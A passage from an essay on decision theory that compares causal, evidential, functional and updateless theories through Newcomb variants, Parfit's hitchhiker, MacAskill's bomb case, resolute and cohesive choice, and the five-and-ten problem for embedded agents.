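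Kment points to a difference between the past bet and Newcomb's problem. A contestant who has seen into the opaque box can still take one box or two. In the past bet, an agent who learned everything her decision doesn't affect would know yesterday's state and the laws, and so would know what she was going to do. One of her options would be incompatible with what she knew, and Kment doubts that she would assign it any value. Two-boxers justify taking both boxes by saying that they would do so if they were fully informed, but the agent can't justify raising her arm in this way. A causalist who still recommends raising it has to rely on what would have happened in a history that the agent is certain is not actual.

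Physics can't settle the question, because the bets require only that the agent believe in determinism. It would help to know when a fact is outside her influence. The past and the laws both seem to be outside it, yet under determinism they imply her act, which she does influence. Schwarz concludes that a fact can be within our control even if it follows from facts that are not. Kment has to draw an even finer distinction, on which the agent's decision does not affect the laws together with yesterday's state but may affect the laws together with tomorrow's state, although under determinism each combination implies the other. If someone could justify that distinction without appealing to verdicts about bets, a causalist would have a principled reason to hold both the past and the laws fixed, and to stop giving weight to histories in which the agent does what they rule out.

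## Should a plan be judged before or after its maker learns the facts?

Under both CDT and EDT, a contestant who has already looked into the opaque box should take both boxes. So anyone who thinks she should still leave the $1,000 has to judge her act as part of a plan, using the probabilities she had before she looked. UDT works this way, and so do some older theories that don't mention programs.

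### A rescue and a full box

In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a traveler stranded in the desert will die unless a driver rescues him, and she will do so only if she predicts that he will pay her, say, $1,000 once they reach town. Suppose he values his life at 1,000,000 and each dollar at 1, and that promises and gratitude mean nothing to him. Once he is in town, he ends up with 999,000 if he pays and 1,000,000 if he keeps the money. He is already safe, so under both CDT and EDT he should keep it. But if the driver never misjudges anyone, she leaves travelers who would keep the money to die. The plan to pay is therefore worth 999,000 when judged from the desert, and the plan to refuse is worth 0.

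Gary Drescher described a similar variant of Newcomb's problem in 2006, in which both boxes are transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box if she saw the large one full. A policy must cover both what she does if the large box is full and what she does if it is empty. With a perfect predictor, the four policies have the following outcomes.

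| If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | What she finds | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the small box | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Leaves the small box | Leaves the small box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Leaves the small box | Empty | $0 |

If she chooses a policy in advance, she should plan to leave the small box when the large one is full, since this gets her $1,000,000 and the best alternative gets her $1,000. If she chooses an act while looking at a full box, she should take both, since this gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

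She most prefers the history in which the large box is full and she takes both boxes, but no policy in the table leads to it. The large box is full only if she would leave the small one on seeing it full, so whenever it is full, she leaves the small one. Yet when she stands in front of a full box, nothing prevents her from also taking the $1,000 in the small one. So she has to decide whether to choose among the histories that fit what she now sees or among those that some policy of hers could have led to.

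The two policies have different expected payoffs even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right 99% of the time, planning to leave the small box when the large one is full, and to take both otherwise, has an expected payoff of 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 1,000 = 990,010. Always taking both has an expected payoff of 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two cases equivalent and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that death in the desert stands out in one story and the money left behind stands out in the other, and that the hitchhiker's case also has moral overtones. A traveler who feels he owes the driver her fare can pay her for ordinary causal reasons, which is why the traveler here cares only about his life and his money.

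### Timing is separate from causation

A causalist who evaluates policies without updating on what she sees will leave the small box, so leaving it doesn't require a belief in non-causal choice. MacDermott and colleagues show this by treating the agent's policy as something that can be set, much as a causalist treats an act. She leaves the box because the prediction depends causally on her policy. She will still defect against an identical copy, because her policy doesn't causally influence the copy's. The table gives their results for six theories.

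| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, large one full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Takes both | Defects |
| EDT | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| FDT with updating | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Takes one | Defects |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |
| FDT | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |

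Only the updateless theories recommend leaving the small box, whichever supposition function they use. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent who compares policies will still take both boxes if it first updates on the box being full, because it then considers only worlds where the box is full.

### Plans without promises

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to leaving the small box if they knew in advance they would face the problem. Long before FDT, some philosophers thought a rational agent could get the same benefit without a binding device. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent updates her beliefs as usual but carries out the plan she adopted earlier, even if a different act now looks better. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit David Gauthier with advocating choice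 among whole policies in 1994. They also note that the best policy is often to do what looks best after updating, so choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act after updating usually lead to the same act.

A case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) shows that the two judgments can differ even without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes by going faster and faster. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 for her. Accepting any single piece doesn't affect whether she accepts infinitely many, so she does better by accepting each one. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece or nearly 1 by stopping after the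 hundredth.

Arntzenius and colleagues concluded that Eve isn't irrational but merely unlucky to lack a way of binding herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defense of ordinary decision theory. If Eve could bind herself, she would have extra options and so would face a different problem. Telling her that she would do well in that problem doesn't help her in this one. The defense would be better if no rule could save an agent who can't bind herself, but Meacham constructs one that does. It values a strategy S, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, by

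U(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) · v₀(w).

Here P₀ and v₀ are the agent's initial credences and values, and P₀(w : S) is the probability of history w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be causal or evidential. She then does whatever the best strategy assigns to the problem she faces. Eve has no best strategy, because one more piece is always better. But she may follow a strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit, so she may stop.

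Unlike resolute choice, Meacham's "cohesive" rule doesn't require the agent to have made a plan beforehand, so it can apply to a hitchhiker who had never thought about rescue until the driver stopped. She can also act on what she has learned, since a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different current credences. What she learns affects which act she performs, but not how she compares strategies.

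Meacham also describes a betting case from Arntzenius (2008) in which an evidentialist does worse by updating. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox wins more, and if she hears that she will lose, it loses less. Under EDT she therefore always backs the Red Sox, and she can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. If she had chosen a policy before hearing the predictions, she would have backed the Yankees and expected to win $7. A causalist backs the Yankees anyway, because neither the prediction nor her bet affects the game.

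Cohesive choice also has problems. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking is better than staying at home, so under cohesive choice she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. She would do better to treat her later weakness as a fact about the world and stay at home.

### Taking the box with the bomb in it

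Critics of updateless choice usually begin with cases where following the plan harms the agent and its benefits are no longer available. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer targets people only after predicting, very reliably, that they will pay. The victim will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone.

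Suppose ruin would cost a blackmail victim $100,000, and the blackmailer mistakenly targets one in a million people who would refuse to pay. A policy of refusing then costs ten cents on average, while a policy of paying costs about $1. But once he has been blackmailed, the victim must choose between losing $1 and losing $100,000. Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is only a judgment about the case and that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

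MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because the predictor expected her to take Right. Had the predictor expected her to take Left, it would have been empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a prediction.

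Judged before the prediction, a plan to take Right costs her $100 almost every time. A plan to take Left is harmless except in one case in 10²⁴, when she burns to death. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars, taking Left is the better plan when D is less than about 10²⁶. Under FDT, an agent with such values should take Left even while looking at the bomb. This conflicts with a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the one that brings her the most.

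The case works only if the predictor asked what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. A reader of MacAskill's critique noted that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, a better policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. An agent with that policy nearly always saves the $100 and never burns. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, though, an updateless agent with those values should take Left.

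*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by appealing to the subjunctive dependence between the agent's choice and the prediction. But a critic can accept this dependence and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to take Left after she has seen the bomb.

FDT's supporters also say that its followers end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom one compares. CDT's followers do better among people already facing a blackmailer or a full box, but FDT's followers do better if one also counts how seldom they face a blackmailer and how often they face a full box. This resembles the argument over why two-boxers aren't rich, except that everyone in these comparisons knows which group she is in.

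Schwarz adds a case in which FDT's followers do worse over their whole lives. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and his decision can't change that.

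### How to put an agent into a problem

Demski, an AI researcher who replied to MacAskill's critique, thinks the bomb story leaves out part of the decision problem. The predictor in the story has a known failure rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. Demski proposes that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls a "construction". The construction gives the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, and Demski would judge agents by how well they do across them. On this view, the agent who burns is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost.

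The comparison with a losing gambler is weaker than it looks, because the gambler can't get her money back, while the agent in front of the bomb hasn't yet taken the box. She is still deciding whether to follow through on her plan, and nobody can force her to.

A more exact version of the argument distinguishes decision-points from decision problems. A decision-point consists of an agent's state of mind and the acts available to her, such as when she sees a full box and can take one box or two. A decision procedure selects an act at each decision-point. A decision problem is a process that takes any decision procedure, runs it at one or more decision-points, including some the agent may never reach, and produces a world and a payoff. The result can depend on what the procedure would choose, but not on the procedure's code.

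This makes it possible to check whether a given agent could ever be in the situation described. A problem is observation-calibrated for an agent if what it leads her to expect matches what happens when agents like her face it. The smoking lesion problem fails this test for causal agents, because they are told that smokers tend to have the lesion, but if they all follow CDT, they all smoke, so smoking among them doesn't indicate a lesion. The transparent boxes problem passes, because an agent who would take both boxes nearly always finds the large one empty and correctly believes that it is empty.

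If one judges procedures by their average payoff in observation-calibrated problems, the best response to the transparent boxes is to leave the small box when the large one is full, and the best response to the bomb, for an agent with the values above, is to take Left. UDT is optimal by this standard because the standard is nearly the same as UDT's own rule.

A stricter condition gives a different result. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever the process uses her procedure, even if the predictor is only imagining her. An agent who seems to see a full box must then accept that she may exist only in the predictor's calculation. If she also cares about the real agent's winnings, she can update on everything she knows and still leave the small box, because her choice may determine whether the predictor fills the large one. Those who prefer observation calibration think it covers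 more cases, but have not proved it. The choice between the two conditions already involves a view about updating, so it is hard to use calibration as independent support for setting aside what one has learned.

### Whether there are two questions or one

MacAskill thinks FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". He distinguishes a standard for right acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. CDT and EDT evaluate acts, but FDT's supporters seem to be evaluating procedures or kinds of agent when they praise the lifetime results of agents who follow it.

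MacAskill would apply CDT to all of these. On his "global" version, keeping the fare is the right act for a hitchhiker who has reached town, and being someone who pays is the right disposition. If that disposition leads him to pay, he acts irrationally, even though the disposition was rational to have. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the act and the disposition are different things.

One reply is that the two evaluations can't stay separate, because an agent is a collection of related decisions that serve common purposes, much as an animal's heart and teeth both help it to live. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. If a different set of choices would serve the aims she has at each point at least as well, and at some points better, then she is failing in some way to act as a single agent.

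This requirement is attractive, but it doesn't by itself favor leaving the small box. An agent who sees a full box and wants money only in the actual world would lose $1,000 by switching to the updateless policy, so the switch isn't an improvement by her standards. The reply's defender similarly concedes that an agent may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if she cares only about how things go in whichever world turns out to be real. The reply works only for an agent whose purposes stay the same whatever she observes.

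A proposal from July 2026 instead treats the dispute as one about commitment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to paying the driver and refusing the blackmailer. An agent could therefore commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. She would then behave much as FDT recommends, without having to claim that burning to death is the rational choice. If a person could bring herself to do it, she would take Left out of loyalty to her earlier self.

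This explains how someone might act on a plan whose benefits are gone, and it makes updateless behavior look less like a miscalculation. But a causal agent has reason to commit herself only where the commitment can influence a prediction. Meacham describes a predictor who made her prediction before the agent was born, so no commitment by the agent can affect it. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has predicted us so closely so far. The agent in front of the bomb may also still be able to break her commitment. If she can, she again has to decide whether an earlier plan gives her a reason to die, and if she can't, she no longer has a choice to make.

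### Objections to FDT that have nothing to do with timing

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice depends too much on how the predictor works. If the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, FDT appears to recommend taking both, although the case for one-boxing does not seem to depend on such details. He also imagines gradually turning a simple physical process, such as a lesion, into a sophisticated predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. A defender can answer that all theories of this kind have sharp thresholds, since a small change in the odds can reverse which act has the higher expected value. But FDT's threshold depends on what counts as representing an algorithm, which its supporters have not defined.

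He doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. Suppose two calculators are identical except that one displays a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. They run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same on both, but the same algorithm in different notations if its meaning is reversed on one. A natural reply is that knowing either display would tell us the other, whatever we call the algorithms. This makes the relation between the calculators less arbitrary, but it also brings FDT closer to EDT, which relies on evidence in general.

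Schwarz objects to the impossible suppositions. If the agent supposes that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, her beliefs contradict one another and no longer form an ordinary probability function. He suggests that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible. An updateless theory that used this supposition would avoid both his objection and MacAskill's doubts about algorithms, but not the objection about the bomb.

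According to a 2025 argument that takes FDT's aims as given, one formulation of FDT does not endorse itself. In the example, someone copies a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, with one randomly made a guard and the other an inmate. The inmate gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. The guard's corresponding payoffs are each one point higher. Before learning her role, the agent would choose the policy of cooperating in either role, which is worth 2.5 on average, over the policy of defecting in either role, which is worth 1.5.

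But in the formulation that Yudkowsky and Soares published, the guard considers changing only what FDT outputs for someone who has learned she is a guard. Since a function can give different answers to different inputs, the guard treats the inmate's choice as fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. An agent who knew the game was coming would not want to follow this version of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which solves the problem just as UDT1.1 does. The argument's author accepted this reply, but the argument still shows that using the right kind of dependence isn't enough, and that an agent who wants to act on the best plan has to evaluate the plan as a whole.

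### How much should the planner set aside?

A theory that evaluates plans by earlier probabilities has to specify how much earlier. MacAskill gives the example of someone choosing a sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado to hummus, but he has now tried both and knows he prefers hummus. Judged by his earlier beliefs, avocado seems better. Demski answers that the best plan by those beliefs was to eat whichever he turned out to like, so an updateless agent eats hummus. Demski is right, because nobody rewarded him for what he would have eaten in other circumstances. When somebody does offer such rewards, the best plan can depend on which earlier probabilities the theory uses.

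Suppose the agent with the transparent boxes once thought there was a 40% chance that only the perfect predictor existed and a 60% chance that only a certain patron did. The patron is as perceptive as the predictor and has no boxes, but gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the predictor's large box full. The agent has since learned that only the predictor exists, and she now sees that the large box is full.

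| What she sets aside | Value of leaving the small box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| That the box is full | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| That the box is full and that the predictor exists | 400,000 | 600,400 |

She should take both boxes if she sets aside nothing, leave the small one if she sets aside what she sees, and take both again if she also sets aside which being exists. Pure UDT requires her to set aside everything she has learned. Its usual advice about the transparent boxes therefore depends on the assumption that she originally thought predictors were more likely than such patrons. This assumption seems reasonable, but it isn't part of the story.

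Meacham considers several candidates for the initial credences. The agent's first actual credences would be an arbitrary choice, since they may be those of an infant. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those of an ideal person in her situation. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one reasonable set of credences to have without evidence. If there is more than one, two agents who now agree about everything could rationally make different choices because their initial credences differed. Meacham also describes a version in which the agent averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been, which at least lets her apply the rule without knowing them.

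The question is harder when the facts are mathematical. A planner who must set aside her knowledge of the trillionth digit of pi still needs enough arithmetic to compare plans, and there is no generally accepted rule for which mathematical truths she may keep. CDT and EDT avoid this difficulty because they use only the agent's current beliefs.

### Valuing gambles and keeping plans

So far the agents have all maximized expected utility. For such an agent, the best plan agrees with the act that will be best later if two conditions hold. Her choice of plan must not affect the probability of what she will observe, and what she does after one observation must not affect her payoffs after another. Under these conditions the two agree because the value of a plan is the average of the values it will have after each possible observation. The transparent boxes violate the first condition, since her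 plan determines whether the box she sees will probably be full or empty.

A 2026 analysis of how the parts of a decision theory constrain one another examines theories that let a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. For instance, she might value a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose a fair coin pays her $300 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she chooses between a sure $100 and a second toss that pays $300 or nothing.

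Before the first toss, planning to take the sure $100 is worth 100 + (½)² · 200 = 150, and planning to toss again is worth (¾)² · 300 = 168.75, so she plans to toss again. But if the first coin lands tails, the sure $100 is worth 100 and the second toss is worth (½)² · 300 = 75, so she changes her mind and takes the $100. The case involves no prediction, and she has learned only what she knew she might learn. She would pay up to $18.75 to have to decide before the first toss.

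Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that if an agent treats each remaining choice the same way wherever it occurs in a larger sequence, then under some further conditions she must maximize expected utility. A cautious agent can instead keep to her original plan, though she must then sometimes act against her current preferences. If she can foresee the whole of a finite sequence of offers, and always prefers one plan to another when it is at least as good in every state and better in some, then carrying out her best plan can't leave her worse off in every state than if she had refused all the offers.

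So whether it makes sense for an agent to stick to a plan depends partly on how she values risk, but choosing to be updateless doesn't determine how she should value a plan. In counterfactual mugging with a price of $100, an updateless agent who maximizes expected money pays if the prize is above $100, while one who is cautious in the way just described pays only if it is above $300.

### What would settle the dispute

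More examples of agents getting rich or burning to death are unlikely to settle this question. Both sides agree that people who would leave the small box usually end up with more money, and that anyone who sees a full box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They disagree about which of these comparisons an agent should use.

A principled account of the prior would strengthen the case for judging plans by it. Such an account would have to explain either why the agent should ignore the contents of the box but not facts that reverse the advice, or why she should accept the reversal. Without one, updateless theories may still be useful for designing an agent to face a known range of problems, since the designer can supply the prior. They are less plausible as accounts of what is rational for an agent who has learned something the designer didn't know.

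Those who judge acts rather than plans also have something to explain. In the desert, the traveler can foresee everything he will know and want when he reaches town, and he still wishes he could stop himself from acting on that knowledge and those wants. He won't discover that his plan rested on a mistake. If it is rational for him to abandon the plan anyway, it must be because the rescue no longer counts as a reason to pay once it has happened. A causalist will think this obvious, but to persuade anyone else, she would need an argument that doesn't assume that only what an act can still bring about matters.

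The two sides might also be describing agents who care about different things. If an agent cares only about the history she is actually in, a plan's success in histories she has ruled out doesn't matter to her. It does matter if she cares how her way of choosing would do across all the situations she might have faced. If both concerns are reasonable, arguments about rationality alone can't show whether the traveler should pay, because the answer depends on what he wanted the plan for.

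## Can a real decision-maker reason with whole histories?

To act on any of these theories, an agent must value entire histories and work out which ones are compatible with each action she might take. People rarely do this consciously, and some critics doubt that anyone could.

### Preferences about entire lives

The blog post *a confusion about preference orderings* begins with a diagram in which letters stand for states of the world and arrows show which states an agent prefers. Its readers discussed an agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Decision theorists usually call such an agent irrational, because someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started with less money. One reader objected that the agent might like going around in circles. If its preferences are about histories rather than momentary states, it could most prefer a history in which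 it keeps paying to go around.

The post's author thought that this would make the theory irrelevant to real decisions. Nobody ever chooses between two complete accounts of the rest of her life. Anyone who did would have no ready preference and would have to construct one from her feelings about particular events. Rationality would also require very little of her, because even if she wanted something completely different at every moment, her wants would still fit some ranking of histories.

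The reader replied that people can have preferences about histories without thinking about every detail. Most people who are going to get $100 don't mind which of two exact states the universe was in five billion years ago, so a decision theorist can treat the two histories as one outcome.

The argument about fees also holds in a restricted form. Suppose someone likes green shirts on weekends and red ones on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. Nobody is exploiting her. But suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She starts with a ticket for a red shirt, trades it for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back. If she cares only about money and what she wears, she is worse off by her own standards than if she had never traded.

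The reader is right about ordinary choices, but how much an agent can leave out depends on her decision theory. She can safely leave out a detail if she doesn't care about it, or if it would add the same amount to the value of every act. Suppose Ana is only 50% confident that she promised her uncle to keep his orchard, so that keeping it is worth 4 and selling it is worth 5. She also adds 4 to the value of any history in which he trusted her. Under CDT, her credence that he trusted her is the same whatever she does, so she can ignore his trust and sell. Under EDT, if that credence is 80% given that she keeps the orchard and 40% given that she sells it, keeping is worth 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 and selling is worth 5 + 1.6 = 6.6. An evidentialist who left out his trust would wrongly sell. Evidentialists need more detailed histories than causalists do, because an act can be evidence about many things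 that it doesn't affect.

Someone can lack a preference between two histories without being indifferent between them. She may be unable to rank a life as a surgeon against a life as a musician, even if the surgeon earns $100 more. If she had been indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her prefer the surgeon's life. A value function can't represent this, because it gives every history a number, so any two histories are either ranked or tied. She could use several value functions and act only where they agree, but then she would sometimes get no advice. This limit applies to both causal and non-causal theories. It doesn't affect the standard cases, since a contestant who wants money can rank the four kinds of history in Newcomb's problem.

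### Taking $5 when $10 is on the table

An agent that knows how it works faces another difficulty, because a fixed procedure has only one possible output, so all but one of the acts it compares are impossible. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how this can go wrong for an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays it the amount on the bill it takes.

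The agent searches for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, though one would expect it to find none.

The statement responsible, S, is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

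1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after the condition, so the second half of S is also true.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much from the two pieces of code.
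5. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P.
6. So S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

None of these steps is mistaken, and S is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and this is true only because it takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and the agent never finds out what would happen if it took the $10.

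The agent takes the $5 because of an arbitrary feature of its code, which acts on a proof only if the proof favors the $5. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about the two bills. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But in a universe that is harder to predict, that proof gets longer, while the misleading proof stays almost the same length.

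The problem also arises when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a small chance that a cosmic ray will disturb its circuits makes the probability defined but not necessarily sensible. For example, an agent that nearly always turns left may expect that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane, and that its insanity would have many bad consequences. It might then keep turning left for that reason alone.

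Another remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns what happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this to the "chicken rule" for agents that use proofs. That rule makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take, so if its proofs are reliable, it can never find such a proof.

An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploration when other people can predict it. *Embedded Agency* describes an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the explorer could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if she stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that she was untrustworthy.

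People choosing between $5 and $10 have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may think that if she took the $5, she would have to be blind. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because the $5 still looks worse. *Embedded Agency* concludes that people are doing something here that researchers don't yet understand.

### Reasoning about what can't happen

A counterpossible is a claim about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein tried to base a decision theory on such claims.

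One attempt uses graphs like Yudkowsky's, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. But nobody has explained how to construct such a graph. It would have to show that another machine runs the same algorithm, even if that machine's code is disguised or in a different programming language. It would also have to cover an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. It is also unclear how changing one node should affect the rest of the graph, since many algorithms are correlated with the agent's without referring to it.

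The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The blog post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes the basic setup, in which the world is a short program that calls the agent's program. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the world program puts nothing in the opaque box if the agent returns "two boxes" and $1,000,000 if it doesn't. It then adds up the agent's winnings. From this code, the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent doesn't have to identify copies of itself, because the proof covers every place where its output matters.

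Soares and Fallenstein's procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for an action that provably leads to each one, and takes the first such action it finds. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

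This procedure also takes the $10 bill. It first looks for a way to get $10, and there is a simple proof from the universe's code that taking the $10 bill works. A misleading proof that taking the $5 yields $10 could exist only if the agent could prove that it won't take the $5. But if it found the misleading proof first, it would take the $5, which would contradict what it had proved. In the original problem, the misleading proof was about the bill the agent left behind, so nothing the agent did could contradict it.

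The procedure defines the best choice but isn't a practical way to find it, because it requires a hypothetical device that can tell whether a proof exists. It also doesn't handle chance, and it fails when the relevant facts have no proof, as may happen when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do. It can also give wrong answers about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, where High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that this program never chooses Medium, so it can trivially prove that if the program chose Medium, it would get 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it will identify Medium as the program's best action.

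A causal agent also has to imagine doing things that its code rules out, and someone has to decide which part of its physical workings counts as "the action". But once that is decided, there is a general method for working out what would follow. Soares acknowledges in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent, that researchers had no such method for timeless theories. Having such a method makes causal theories easier to use, though it doesn't show that they are right.

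### Deciding and finding out

If an agent has only one possible output, it may seem that she can only wait to learn what it is. *Decisions are not about changing the world* accepts this. On this view, people are like passengers in a car who believe they are driving, and making a decision is the experience of discovering which possible world is actual. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is then trivial, because no possible world contains a two-boxer who gets the million.

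This account ranks the worlds an agent might turn out to be in, but it doesn't give her a way to choose. Its defender said in discussion that it wasn't meant to be a decision theory, though he admitted he couldn't help looking for advice about his own decisions. The account also doesn't settle which worlds to rank. An agent's procedure gives the same output in every world where she has the same information. To include both worlds where she takes one box and worlds where she takes two, we first need a view about how her output could have been different, and causalists and their critics disagree about that.

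*Learning can be deciding* offers a better comparison. I need information about the atmosphere to find out whether it will rain in Paris at midnight, but I can find out whether I will blink in the next five seconds by deciding to blink. In the second case I still learn something about the world, but I do so by making it true.

Soares argues, contrary to the passenger view, that decisions are "for making bad outcomes inconsistent". A programmer writes an agent's code so that it would be a contradiction for the agent to choose anything but the action it ranks highest. According to Soares, all of an agent's power to decide comes from creating such contradictions, so imagining impossible histories is a normal part of choosing.

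In his first example, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it normally would, and it would then need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent is told that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray hits it. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit it and that it faced a net loss of $900. Its choice makes the claim true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 anyway, which shows that the claim was false. An agent that treats its choice only as evidence can therefore end up with less money because it believes a claim that would otherwise have been false.

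In another example, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. The predictor sends her a letter explaining the scheme if either the rumor is false and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumor is true and she won't pay.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
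| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that she has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Soares thinks she should refuse, as does a causalist. Her willingness to pay affects only whether she gets a letter, not whether she has termites. If she has termites with probability t, refusing saves her 1,000(1 − t) dollars on average.

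The homeowner's procedure can rule out a letter to a termite-free house without anyone ever receiving one, because the predictor has to work out what the procedure would return on the input "letter" to decide whether to send it. As Soares puts it, forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". One might object that if she is someone who refuses, the predictor was never going to send that letter, and nobody can make an outcome inconsistent if it was inconsistent all along. A more careful description refers to inputs instead of situations, because the predictor can work out her response to an input even if the situation never occurs.

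Soares's account is more plausible than the passenger view, because it explains why it matters how an agent deliberates. But it doesn't favor FDT over CDT, since a CDT agent also takes the $100 and refuses to pay for the letter. The two theories still disagree about which impossible histories an agent should imagine when she faces Newcomb's oracle.

### How much correlation there really is

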